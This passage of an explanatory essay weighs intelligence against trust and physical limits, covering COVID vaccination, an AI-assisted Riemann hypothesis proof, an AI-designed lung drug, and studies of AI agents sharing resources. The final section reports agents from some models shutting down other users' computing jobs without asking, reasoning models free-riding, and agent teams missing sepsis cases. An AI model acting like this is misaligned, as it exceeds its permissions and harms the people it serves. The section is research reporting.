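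A dose doesn't necessarily do more good in a poor country, because poor countries have younger populations. By Watson and colleagues' figures, 10,000 doses prevented an average of about 46 deaths in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones. But rich countries vaccinated the people most at risk first, and many of their later doses went to people in little danger. Ioannidis and colleagues calculate that it took about 5,400 doses to prevent one death overall, but around 100,000 among people under 30, assuming they received a sixth of all doses. Sending some of the doses that rich countries gave to low-risk people to unvaccinated old people elsewhere would almost certainly have saved lives.

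People foresaw this problem in 2020 without needing a scientific breakthrough, and they created COVAX to address it. COVAX ran short because some countries had secured a large share of the supply, companies fell behind on their contracts, and some doses arrived close to their expiry date. India restricted exports, and King reports that production at one Indian company suffered from a lack of materials, which was attributed to American emergency controls. As with carbon dioxide, each government gained by looking after its own people first.

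Cost was not much of an obstacle either. Benjamin and colleagues estimate the delivery cost at $3.70 per person vaccinated and, by their most cautious method, value the first year's benefits at $4.8 trillion. That value relies on Watson and colleagues' model, but even a tenth of that amount would be six times what the vaccines cost.

### Did science do most of the work?

A defender of intelligence can fairly reply that trust only slowed the spread of the virus, whereas vaccines made it much less deadly. Bollyky and colleagues found no association between trust and the share of infected people who died. Vaccines also made people less dependent on the good behaviour of strangers, much as cheap solar panels make countries less dependent on a climate treaty. Trust alone could not have produced a vaccine, and saving even 1.4 million lives, the lowest figure in Ioannidis and colleagues' range,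 is a remarkable achievement.

About two-thirds of the COVID-19 deaths reported by December 2021 came after the first vaccination outside a trial. When Moderna and NIH finished their vaccine design, China had reported a single death. So almost everyone killed by COVID-19 died after the design of a vaccine that would have protected most of them. For some of that time nobody knew whether the vaccine worked, and for much of the rest there weren't enough doses.

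The United States soon had enough vaccine. It had more of the relevant science than any other country, and by the middle of 2021 any adult could get vaccinated for free. The health research organisation KFF estimated in 2022 that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 adult COVID-19 deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. Many people didn't believe the advice or didn't trust those who gave it, and a better vaccine would not have changed that.

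More intelligence might have prevented other failures. The first test kits from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, which left the country barely able to track the virus in February 2020. Contamination at a factory in Maryland ruined 75 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Better process design could plausibly have prevented both. In March 2020 WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, so people scrubbed surfaces when they should have opened windows. Specialists in airborne particles already suspected that it was airborne, so this mistake happened partly because WHO didn't listen to them.

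Good reasoning also made scarce supplies go further. At the end of 2020, Britain decided to delay second doses for up to 12 weeks so that more people could have a first one. Fauci describes a more ambitious plan to design and test a prototype vaccine for each of the seven or eight most threatening families of viruses before an outbreak. With more scientific ability, researchers could probably prepare more prototypes, provided that somebody kept paying for the work. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects, less than five years after mRNA vaccines had proved effective.

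Trust is harder to produce on demand, but it can be built. During the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, many people at first hid the sick and avoided health workers. Bollyky and colleagues describe how Liberia trained local youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and find people who were ill. Somebody had to think of this, which supports the idea that people can use intelligence to create the other things they need to survive. It also worked because each community already had people whom others would let into their homes.

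## AI in mathematics and medicine: where more thinking helps most

Designing a COVID-19 vaccine took two days, but making and testing it took most of a year. Many inventions have a part that somebody can do by thinking and a part that needs factories, patients or other people's consent. Pure mathematics has almost none of the second part, because a proof requires only reasoning, so if intelligence is enough anywhere, it should be enough there. Medicine is a good comparison because AI now does some of the thinking in drug development too, but the drugs still have to be tested on patients.

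### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one, become rarer as numbers get larger, though not in any regular way. The standard formula estimates that there are 50,849,235 of them below a billion, about 1,700 more than the true count of 50,847,534. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that for primes up to x this error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which for a billion is about 31,600. Riemann stated it as a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. Computers had confirmed the claim for more than ten trillion zeros, but there are infinitely many, so no amount of checking could prove it.

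On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov's argument uses the fact that a polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If the polynomial vanishes m times at each of N points, N is at most D/m, so a larger m gives a tighter limit. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times.

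Alpöge's contribution was to see how two different ideas combined in a small test problem, and to steer Claude towards the matching situation in the real one. Claude then proposed imitating the repeats with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum up to X, it suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the one that will astonish other mathematicians. He admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

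The timeline that Claude compiled for him runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with an idea that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, attributes to an OpenAI announcement. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035. Five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

### Checking a proof without touching the world

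Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, without an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic axioms. The check doesn't depend on whether the argument is elegant or its author reliable. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, so programmers have written several versions in different languages, which are unlikely to share a bug.

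*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records Andrew Sutherland's checks at MIT on the day of the announcement. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another in just over three. The faster one needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which a university or a keen amateur can afford.

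A valid proof could still prove a different statement from the one intended. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. They certified the result the day after he released it.

This was possible because a proof contains everything that determines whether it is correct. Nobody has to wait for a cell to grow or a planet to move to check it, and a thousand people can check it at once. Claude could also keep improving the work without learning anything new about the world. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann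 Hypothesis*, reports that it had passed every check by the next day.

### What the proof needed besides Claude

Computing power was another input, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much was used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed the amount. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is unsure how much of Alpöge's success with AI comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing, but suspects that both contribute.

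Claude could also draw on a great deal of earlier work, including the published mathematics and Mathlib, a shared library of results that people had already translated into Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Without that statement, the volunteers would have had to agree on one before they could certify anything.

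But Mathlib was far from complete, and Alpöge's code directly depends on nothing else, so he and Claude had to write Lean proofs of whatever other mathematics the argument used. They used intelligence to build a complement it lacked, and it took weeks at most. This was the most favourable case possible, though, because the missing complement was itself made of reasoning.

It's harder to say whether Claude needed Alpöge. He had been learning the tools for this problem since he was a student, and he chose the approach, but nobody has published a comparison in which Claude tried the problem alone.

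Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, explains the proof in more traditional language, but the proof still rests on thirteen statements that the guide doesn't prove. The mathematician Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was outrageous to release a proof its author didn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, arguing that proving a theorem and understanding it have become separate achievements, and concludes, "Now the work on RH can begin." The million-dollar prize also has to wait, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

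Intelligence was very nearly enough to prove a theorem, given a data centre and a library. But proving a theorem doesn't keep anyone alive, and an idea that does usually has to be put into practice outside the computer.

### A drug for scarred lungs

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually fills the lungs with scar tissue. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it. Without treatment, about half of patients die within three to five years of diagnosis.

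Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used two AI systems to develop a drug called rentosertib. The first searched biological data for a protein to target and identified TNIK, which nobody had previously linked to fibrosis, according to the lead investigator of the current trial. The second generated molecules shaped to fit into a pocket of that protein and block it. The table shows what happened next, with dates based on the company's announcements.

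| Stage | Dates | Time taken | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and choosing the molecule | Mid-2019 to early 2021 | About 18 months | None |
| Animal safety tests and Phase I | Early 2021 to mid-2023 | Just over 2 years | 78 healthy volunteers, plus a separate Chinese trial |
| Phase IIa | Mid-2023 to late 2024 | About 18 months | 71 patients |
| Publishing results and preparing Phase III | Late 2024 to September 2026 | Nearly 2 years | None |
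| Phase III and approval | 2026 to 2029 or 2030, if it succeeds | 3 to 4 years | 320 patients planned |

The AI clearly shortened the first stage. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this stage took 18 months, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* compares that with a typical three to five years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18 months, and a claimed cost of only $150,000, are the industry's own figures. If the timings are right, AI saved 1.5 to 3.5 years on a project that will take ten or eleven. Even if the molecule had been found instantly, patients would still be waiting for it. A patient diagnosed when Insilico chose the molecule had probably died before Phase III began.

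The phase IIa trial lasted 12 weeks for each patient and mainly tested safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four equal groups, three on different doses and one on a placebo, all continuing their usual medicines. Side effects included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium. To see whether the drug worked, doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. Patients can generally notice a change of about 80 millilitres.

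That is a promising difference of almost 119 millilitres, but it rests on only 18 patients in one group and 17 in the other. In the trial report in *Nature Medicine*, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug group and from −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. A rough calculation from those intervals gives a range of −11 to 248 millilitres for the true difference, so it could be zero. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant, but these numbers fall slightly short of the usual standard.

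Lung fibrosis drugs have failed after promising early trials before. Another drug, bexotegrast, also slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week trial, but its maker stopped a larger, longer trial in early 2025 because patients on the drug were having more harmful events than those on placebo.

The Phase III trial of rentosertib should give a much better answer. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) sets a target of 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that the trial covers 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics and will measure how fast lung capacity declines over the year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects that under favourable conditions approval will take three to four years from the start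 of Phase III.

### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

AI could also help by choosing better drugs, even if each one takes as long to test. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with a historical rate of roughly 40% to 65%. In Phase II, four out of ten succeeded, which is about the historical rate.

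Ten drugs are too few to be sure. With four successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Companies also decide which molecules to test and when to call a trial a success. Still, the pattern makes sense. Phase I mostly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule, which depends a lot on its chemistry, and AI has plenty of chemical data to learn from. Phase II tests whether the theory of the disease was right, and the data for that is much worse.

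A higher Phase I success rate is valuable by itself. Suppose half of ordinary drugs pass Phase I, 30% of those pass Phase II, and 60% of those pass Phase III. Then nine in a hundred pass all three. If the Phase I rate rises to 88% and the others stay the same, about sixteen do. Patients would get about 75% more drugs from the same number of candidates, although companies would have to pay for more of the expensive later trials.

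A promising Phase II result may not last either. The American company Recursion used AI to identify an existing compound as a possible treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Scans in a 62-patient trial looked encouraging after a year. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the trend, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

### Amodei's limiting factors

In 2024, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a way to think about such differences. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays the same. Amodei wants people to ask the same about intelligence, and calls the answer its marginal returns. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in days and the idea that they would add very little.

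His list of what would hold them back has five items. The table applies it to the two cases.

| Limiting factor | Riemann hypothesis | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | A computer can check the proof in minutes | Each Phase III patient takes the drug for a year |
| Need for data | Existing theorems, mostly free to read | Measurements from sick people |
| Intrinsic complexity | Enormous, but each step is certain | Nobody can yet predict the effect on a whole body |
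| Constraints from humans | Few, apart from the prize rules | Consent, ethics committees and regulators |
| Physical laws | Limits on computing | Limits on computing and chemistry |

The list fits both fields well. Amodei says the delay from experiments on living things may be impossible to remove. But he thinks the limits loosen with time as intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". Researchers might find laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, or persuade governments to simplify the rules for trials. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

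One of his arguments is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the arithmetic of trial size supports this. Each group needs roughly 16 × (spread ÷ difference)² patients, where the spread is how much patients vary and the difference is the effect doctors hope to detect. In the rentosertib trial, changes in lung capacity had a spread of about 200 millilitres. Detecting a difference of 40 millilitres would take 400 patients per group, while 120 would take about 44 and 240 only 11. If AI designs a drug that works twice as well, researchers can test it on a quarter as many people.

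That shortens recruitment, but it can't show in a month whether a benefit lasts a year. It also doesn't help much with rare side effects. If half of the 320 patients in the Phase III trial take rentosertib and it seriously harms one person in a thousand, the trial has only a 15% chance of including a case. A better model of the human body might predict the harm, but somebody would first have to collect the data to build it and then show that its predictions were reliable.

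Amodei also replies that many drugs can go through trials at the same time, so a ten-year delay doesn't prevent ten times as many drugs from arriving in the eleventh year. This seems right, and it is the best reason to expect a lot from AI in medicine. But it requires ten times as many trials, with the patients, doctors and money to run them. Running trials in parallel also doesn't shorten the delay, which is what matters in an emergency.

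Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, tried to quantify Amodei's phrase. (He is not the Jones who wrote about weak links.) He treats research as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, that complement each other much as in the first formula for Y. Machines and materials take up about a third of research spending. If everything in that third became infinitely productive while people kept doing their own tasks, progress would become 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of that third, because the rest is things such as microscopes and buildings, progress would become 1.44 times as fast.

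Automating human tasks makes a much bigger difference. With infinitely capable machines, automating a quarter of what researchers do would make progress four times as fast, and automating 90% would make it 225 times as fast. Jones expects the share of tasks automated to be highest in fields like pure mathematics and software, and lower in drug development and particle physics. These results depend on how strongly the tasks complement each other. The value Jones uses for this matches the median estimate from a study of hundreds of fields, but that estimate is for people working in teams, not people working with AI.

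His model measures progress per dollar and, like the formulas for Y, leaves out delays such as the year in which patients take rentosertib.

The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that intelligence can keep rising usefully. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where each step eventually adds very little. That may be true in the long run, but if Claude could shorten the expected wait for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis from decades to weeks, the limit in mathematics was evidently well above what humans had managed unaided.

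### Fukuyama's water system

Fukuyama thinks people in Silicon Valley overrate intelligence because they got rich from software, which is easy to copy and rarely requires making an untested physical object. He argues that economic growth in general is limited by our ability to build things in the material world, not by intelligence, which humanity already has more of than ever before.

Fukuyama's best example is clean water. An engineer from an AI company had suggested that advanced AI would soon provide it to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good city water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay higher bills, and unionised workers fear losing their jobs. Shopkeepers object to having their streets dug up, and the finance minister can't raise the taxes. In some places, armed gangs buy water cheaply, resell it at a huge profit and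 will fight to keep doing so. A superintelligent machine might understand all this, he says, but would have no way to overcome these obstacles.

The Riemann hypothesis shows that intelligence can be the binding constraint. For 167 years mathematicians have had paper, time and good reasons to want a proof, and have lacked only the right ideas. Fukuyama could reasonably answer that he was writing about the economy, but lung fibrosis is harder for him to dismiss. Doctors lack a cure because none has been found, not because a water mafia is blocking its use, and finding one takes intelligence as well as trials.

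He also goes too far when he says that no amount of superintelligence could ever simulate how material objects behave. Engineers already use simulations in place of some car crash tests, and he praises AlphaFold, the AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Better predictions can reduce how much testing people need, though some will still be necessary.

He is mostly right about water, but people have solved the problem he describes. In 1993 Phnom Penh's water authority was losing about 72% of its water to leaks and theft. A new director, Ek Sonn Chan, installed meters, sacked corrupt staff, raised prices and cut off powerful customers who didn't pay. Within about 15 years losses had fallen to roughly 6%, and the city had water all day. This needed no new engineering, but deciding what to do first and whom to confront took a lot of intelligence, so a good adviser, human or artificial, could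 have helped. Ek Sonn Chan also had foreign money and the government's backing, and an adviser without those would have achieved very little.

Amodei concedes much of this. He is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent things, and mentions corruption, weak institutions and people who distrust effective treatments. The two men disagree mainly about how far intelligence can overcome obstacles that other people create. The proof and the drug can't resolve that disagreement, because nobody was trying to stop either of them.

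### Why profits lag behind

Companies offer better evidence, because they can buy the same AI as their competitors and still get very different results. Most have gained little so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, only 39% of respondents saw any effect on operating profit, and for most of them it was under 5%.

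Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, offer an explanation for why measured productivity can fall when companies adopt a new technology and rise later, which fits older technologies as well as AI. A company that buys a powerful new machine also has to retrain its staff, redesign its products and change how people work together. Suppose a firm's 100 people make 100 units a week. If ten of them spend a year reorganising the work around AI, the firm makes 90 units a week, and its measured productivity falls by a tenth. The accounts don't include the new way of working as output, although it may be worth more than the software. If the 100 people later make 115 units a week, productivity seems to rise without a cause. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

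"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that counting the hidden investment that accompanies computers and software, such as training and new business processes, would have raised the measured level of American productivity by almost 16% at the end of 2017. Similarly, when factories first adopted electricity, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

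*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) found some direct evidence, in census data on American manufacturers, that productivity falls after firms adopt AI. Firms that had adopted it earlier tended to grow faster later on, but they may have been better run to begin with, which could explain their growth. The data also ends in 2021, before chatbots spread.

The J-curve has the same weakness as the argument that intelligence can build the rest, because anyone disappointed by a technology can always be told to wait. We can test it by checking whether firms that invest more in training and reorganisation gain more from the same software. Studies of computers in the 1990s found that they roughly did. If AI could do most of the reorganising itself, the dip should be getting shorter. AI can already rewrite procedures and connect old databases, but a manager still has to give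 up some control, and staff have to believe that the new system won't be used to replace them.

Insilico is earning money even though its ideas have not passed every test and it has not yet sold any rentosertib to patients. It reported revenue of about $106 million for the first half of 2026 and its first profitable half-year since going public. The growth came from deals with drug companies such as Eli Lilly and Takeda, which have the money and experience to run large trials.

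## AI agents sharing a resource: does capability bring cooperation?

Experiments with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, can partly test whether intelligence overcomes obstacles that others create. Researchers put several agents in a situation where each gains by taking more than its share of a resource, and compare how models of different ability behave.

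### One round of a public goods game

The simplest such situation is the public goods game, a small version of the collective action problem that countries face over carbon dioxide emissions. Suppose four players each have 100 points, and each either puts them all in a common pot or keeps them. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including those who put in nothing.

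| Other players who contribute | Points for a player who contributes | Points for a player who keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

A player always earns 50 more points by keeping their 100 than by contributing them, because the pot doubles contributions and splits them among four players, returning only 50 to the contributor. Yet each player ends up with 200 points if all four contribute and only 100 if none do.

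As with those countries, a player who wants only points hasn't reasoned badly by contributing nothing in a single round, but doing so may be a mistake if the same players meet repeatedly. Economists have proved that cooperation that would fail in a single round can last if the players care enough about future rounds, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) applies this result to AI agents.

### Five agents and a lake

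In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish the same lake for up to 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently.

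If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so each can catch 120 tons over the year. If each takes 20 in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches any more. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tons grow to 50, and each can then take at most five without shrinking the stock further. So even a selfish agent has a good reason to limit its catch, provided the others do too.

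Piatti and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier on the lake and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going all year in eight of its 15 runs. Most of the smaller models used it up in the first month or two.

Two findings look like evidence that capability brings cooperation. Models that were better at calculating a sustainable catch in separate tests also made the resource last longer. When Piatti and colleagues told each agent in one sentence that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, it lasted four months longer on average. They were giving the agents a consequence the agents apparently hadn't worked out, not asking them to be good.

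Talking also helped, because agents usually agreed on a safe limit. When they couldn't talk, they overused the resource by 22% more. The agreed limits are a small example of agents building an institution they lacked, but these agreements were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the group lasted the year in only five of 15 runs.

*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and added reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. These did better than general models of similar size.

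Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Theory of Scene*, which ran the three stories with Qwen3.5, a fairly small recent model, and didn't let the agents talk. With an ordinary prompt, the resource lasted about three of the 12 months on average. Prompts that made each agent predict the others' behaviour gave mixed results. The worst cut the average to two months, perhaps because an agent that expects the others to overfish has a reason to fish first.

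Yuan and colleagues then told each agent to work out whether the resource was contested and how the group should divide it. With this instruction, the resource lasted about ten months. The model was the same, so the improvement came from how people had framed the problem in the prompt. A stronger model might have framed it that way unaided, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Reasoning their way out of contributing

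Public goods games gave nearly the opposite result. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had each model play 100 single-round games in groups of four. The table shows how often each model contributed.

| Developer | Model without reasoning | Model with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2% |
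| DeepSeek | V3: 23% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | The same, with extended thinking: 93% |

Prompting GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps had a similar effect, reducing its contributions from 96% to 33%.

In a single round, that is the correct play for maximizing points, so Li and Shirado also ran ten-round games. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and the partners gradually contributed less. Li and Shirado told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain, so contributing little was somewhat reasonable at first. It was less reasonable by the later rounds, when all-o1 groups still contributed only about 20% of the time.

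*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds, receiving 20 tokens each per round, and could join a group whose members could reward or fine each other. A fine cost the sender one token and the recipient three. Llama 3.3, a model without reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

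Being able to punish free-riders is useful only if agents do it sensibly. The reasoning model o3-mini, on its highest setting, contributed a respectable 12.6 tokens but ended up with about 37 per round, counting the 20 extra tokens that players received for rewards and fines. Agents that contributed nothing and fined nobody would have had 40. Under the game's rules, contributions of 12.6 should have left each agent with about 47.5, so fines must have destroyed the difference.

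### What newer models do

GPT-4o and o1 are old models by now, and the results since then don't fit a simple story in which reasoning makes models selfish.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and three other models on four social dilemmas, including the public goods game. In single rounds, the newer models almost always chose the selfish option, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the prompt told the models to maximise their own points, so those that chose selfishly were following instructions correctly.

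Older models may have been generous partly because they understood the game poorly. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, checked this with a "harmony game", whose payoffs make cooperation the best choice even for a selfish player. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were less consistent, which suggests they were responding partly to what the game looked like rather than to its payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict as the public goods game, the older models also cooperated more with partners whose faces showed friendly emotions.

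Recent models that aren't told to be selfish vary widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model predicted its cooperation rate better than the model's size, generation or use of reasoning did. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's.

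The last round is especially revealing because nobody can retaliate after it. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. That could be a real preference for cooperating or a failure to notice that the game was ending, and Affonso's experiment can't show which.

### Changing the rules instead of the model

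Tewolde and colleagues also kept the models and their selfish instructions but changed the rules. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. A score of 0% means everyone was selfish, and 100% means everyone cooperated fully. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rule | Gain achieved by the original mix | Gain after selection |
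|---|---|---|
| Single round, nothing added | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with their past choices visible | 32% | Not tested |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can choose on the players' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

Contracts work by changing which choice earns a player more points. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. If both agree beforehand that a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, the defector keeps 1 and the cooperator ends up with 2. Each player then scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other does.

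The agents wrote the contracts themselves and voted on them, which is good evidence that intelligence can design a missing institution. But Tewolde and colleagues' software made the payments compulsory. Agents that could write an excellent contract but not enforce it would still be playing the original game.

Verdon relies heavily on selection, but selection among the same models helped or harmed the group depending on rules that somebody had set beforehand. Without contracts, mediators or repeated meetings, it removed the more cooperative models and left everyone worse off. Adding any of these reversed both effects.

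### Agents that work for different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested some of the strongest models of 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks more realistic than games with points. In one task, between four and 16 researchers each had an agent, and they all wanted to run jobs on a shared computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. The study compared these teams of agents with a single agent that handled every researcher's requests.

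Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12% and a single agent achieved 32%. The better model helped in both settings, but a team of Opus 5 agents did no better than a single Sonnet 5 agent.

Much of the problem was that agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. GPT and Qwen agents instead often shut down other people's jobs without asking. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, which makes it hard to judge cooperation by total output alone.

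The single agent also had an unfair advantage, since it saw every request. But missing information doesn't explain all the failures. In a second task, patients' agents had to book urgent appointments at a full clinic, which meant moving another patient's routine visit. When the facts about a patient arrived in pieces and the patient missed the deadline, the Opus 5 agent handling that patient had all the facts in 57% of cases and still didn't make the booking.

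Talking helped a lot at the lake, but it lowered the success rate of the Opus 5 clinic teams from 81% without messages to 69.5% with them, perhaps because all agents could already read shared notes about the patients.

The remedies were simple but differed by task. At the clinic, three instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped in the computing budget task. In a third task, agents placed group orders, but other users' requests often reached them too late. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of the Opus 5 teams' failed runs into successes, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues simply ran them again. People devised all of these remedies. The agents could have appointed a leader or agreed to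 read their messages first, but they seldom organised themselves well enough.

Using copies of one model can make cooperation easier or harder. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) paired 23 models in every combination and found more cooperation between similar ones. But copies tend to make the same choice even when they need to make different ones. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents could have completed eight jobs by splitting up between two services. If they all chose the same service because of a report of success there, the other went unused.

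### Everybody's job and nobody's

A team can fail even when its members' interests don't conflict. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave agents a shared goal and found that teams still often behaved less safely than one agent using the same model.

In their main test, the agents wrote a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose whether to miss the safety target or the budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27 of them. At $4,000 each, that would average $1,080 across all 100 patients.

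One agent working alone leaned towards safety, but a team with a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, missed more cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two weaker models, the drop was one to five points. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at three points. Greater capability therefore had no consistent effect on the gap between the team and the single agent.

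Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger they had noticed outside their own part. The gap averaged 24 points across all the models, but shrank to four after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task, and the study tested only Anthropic models.

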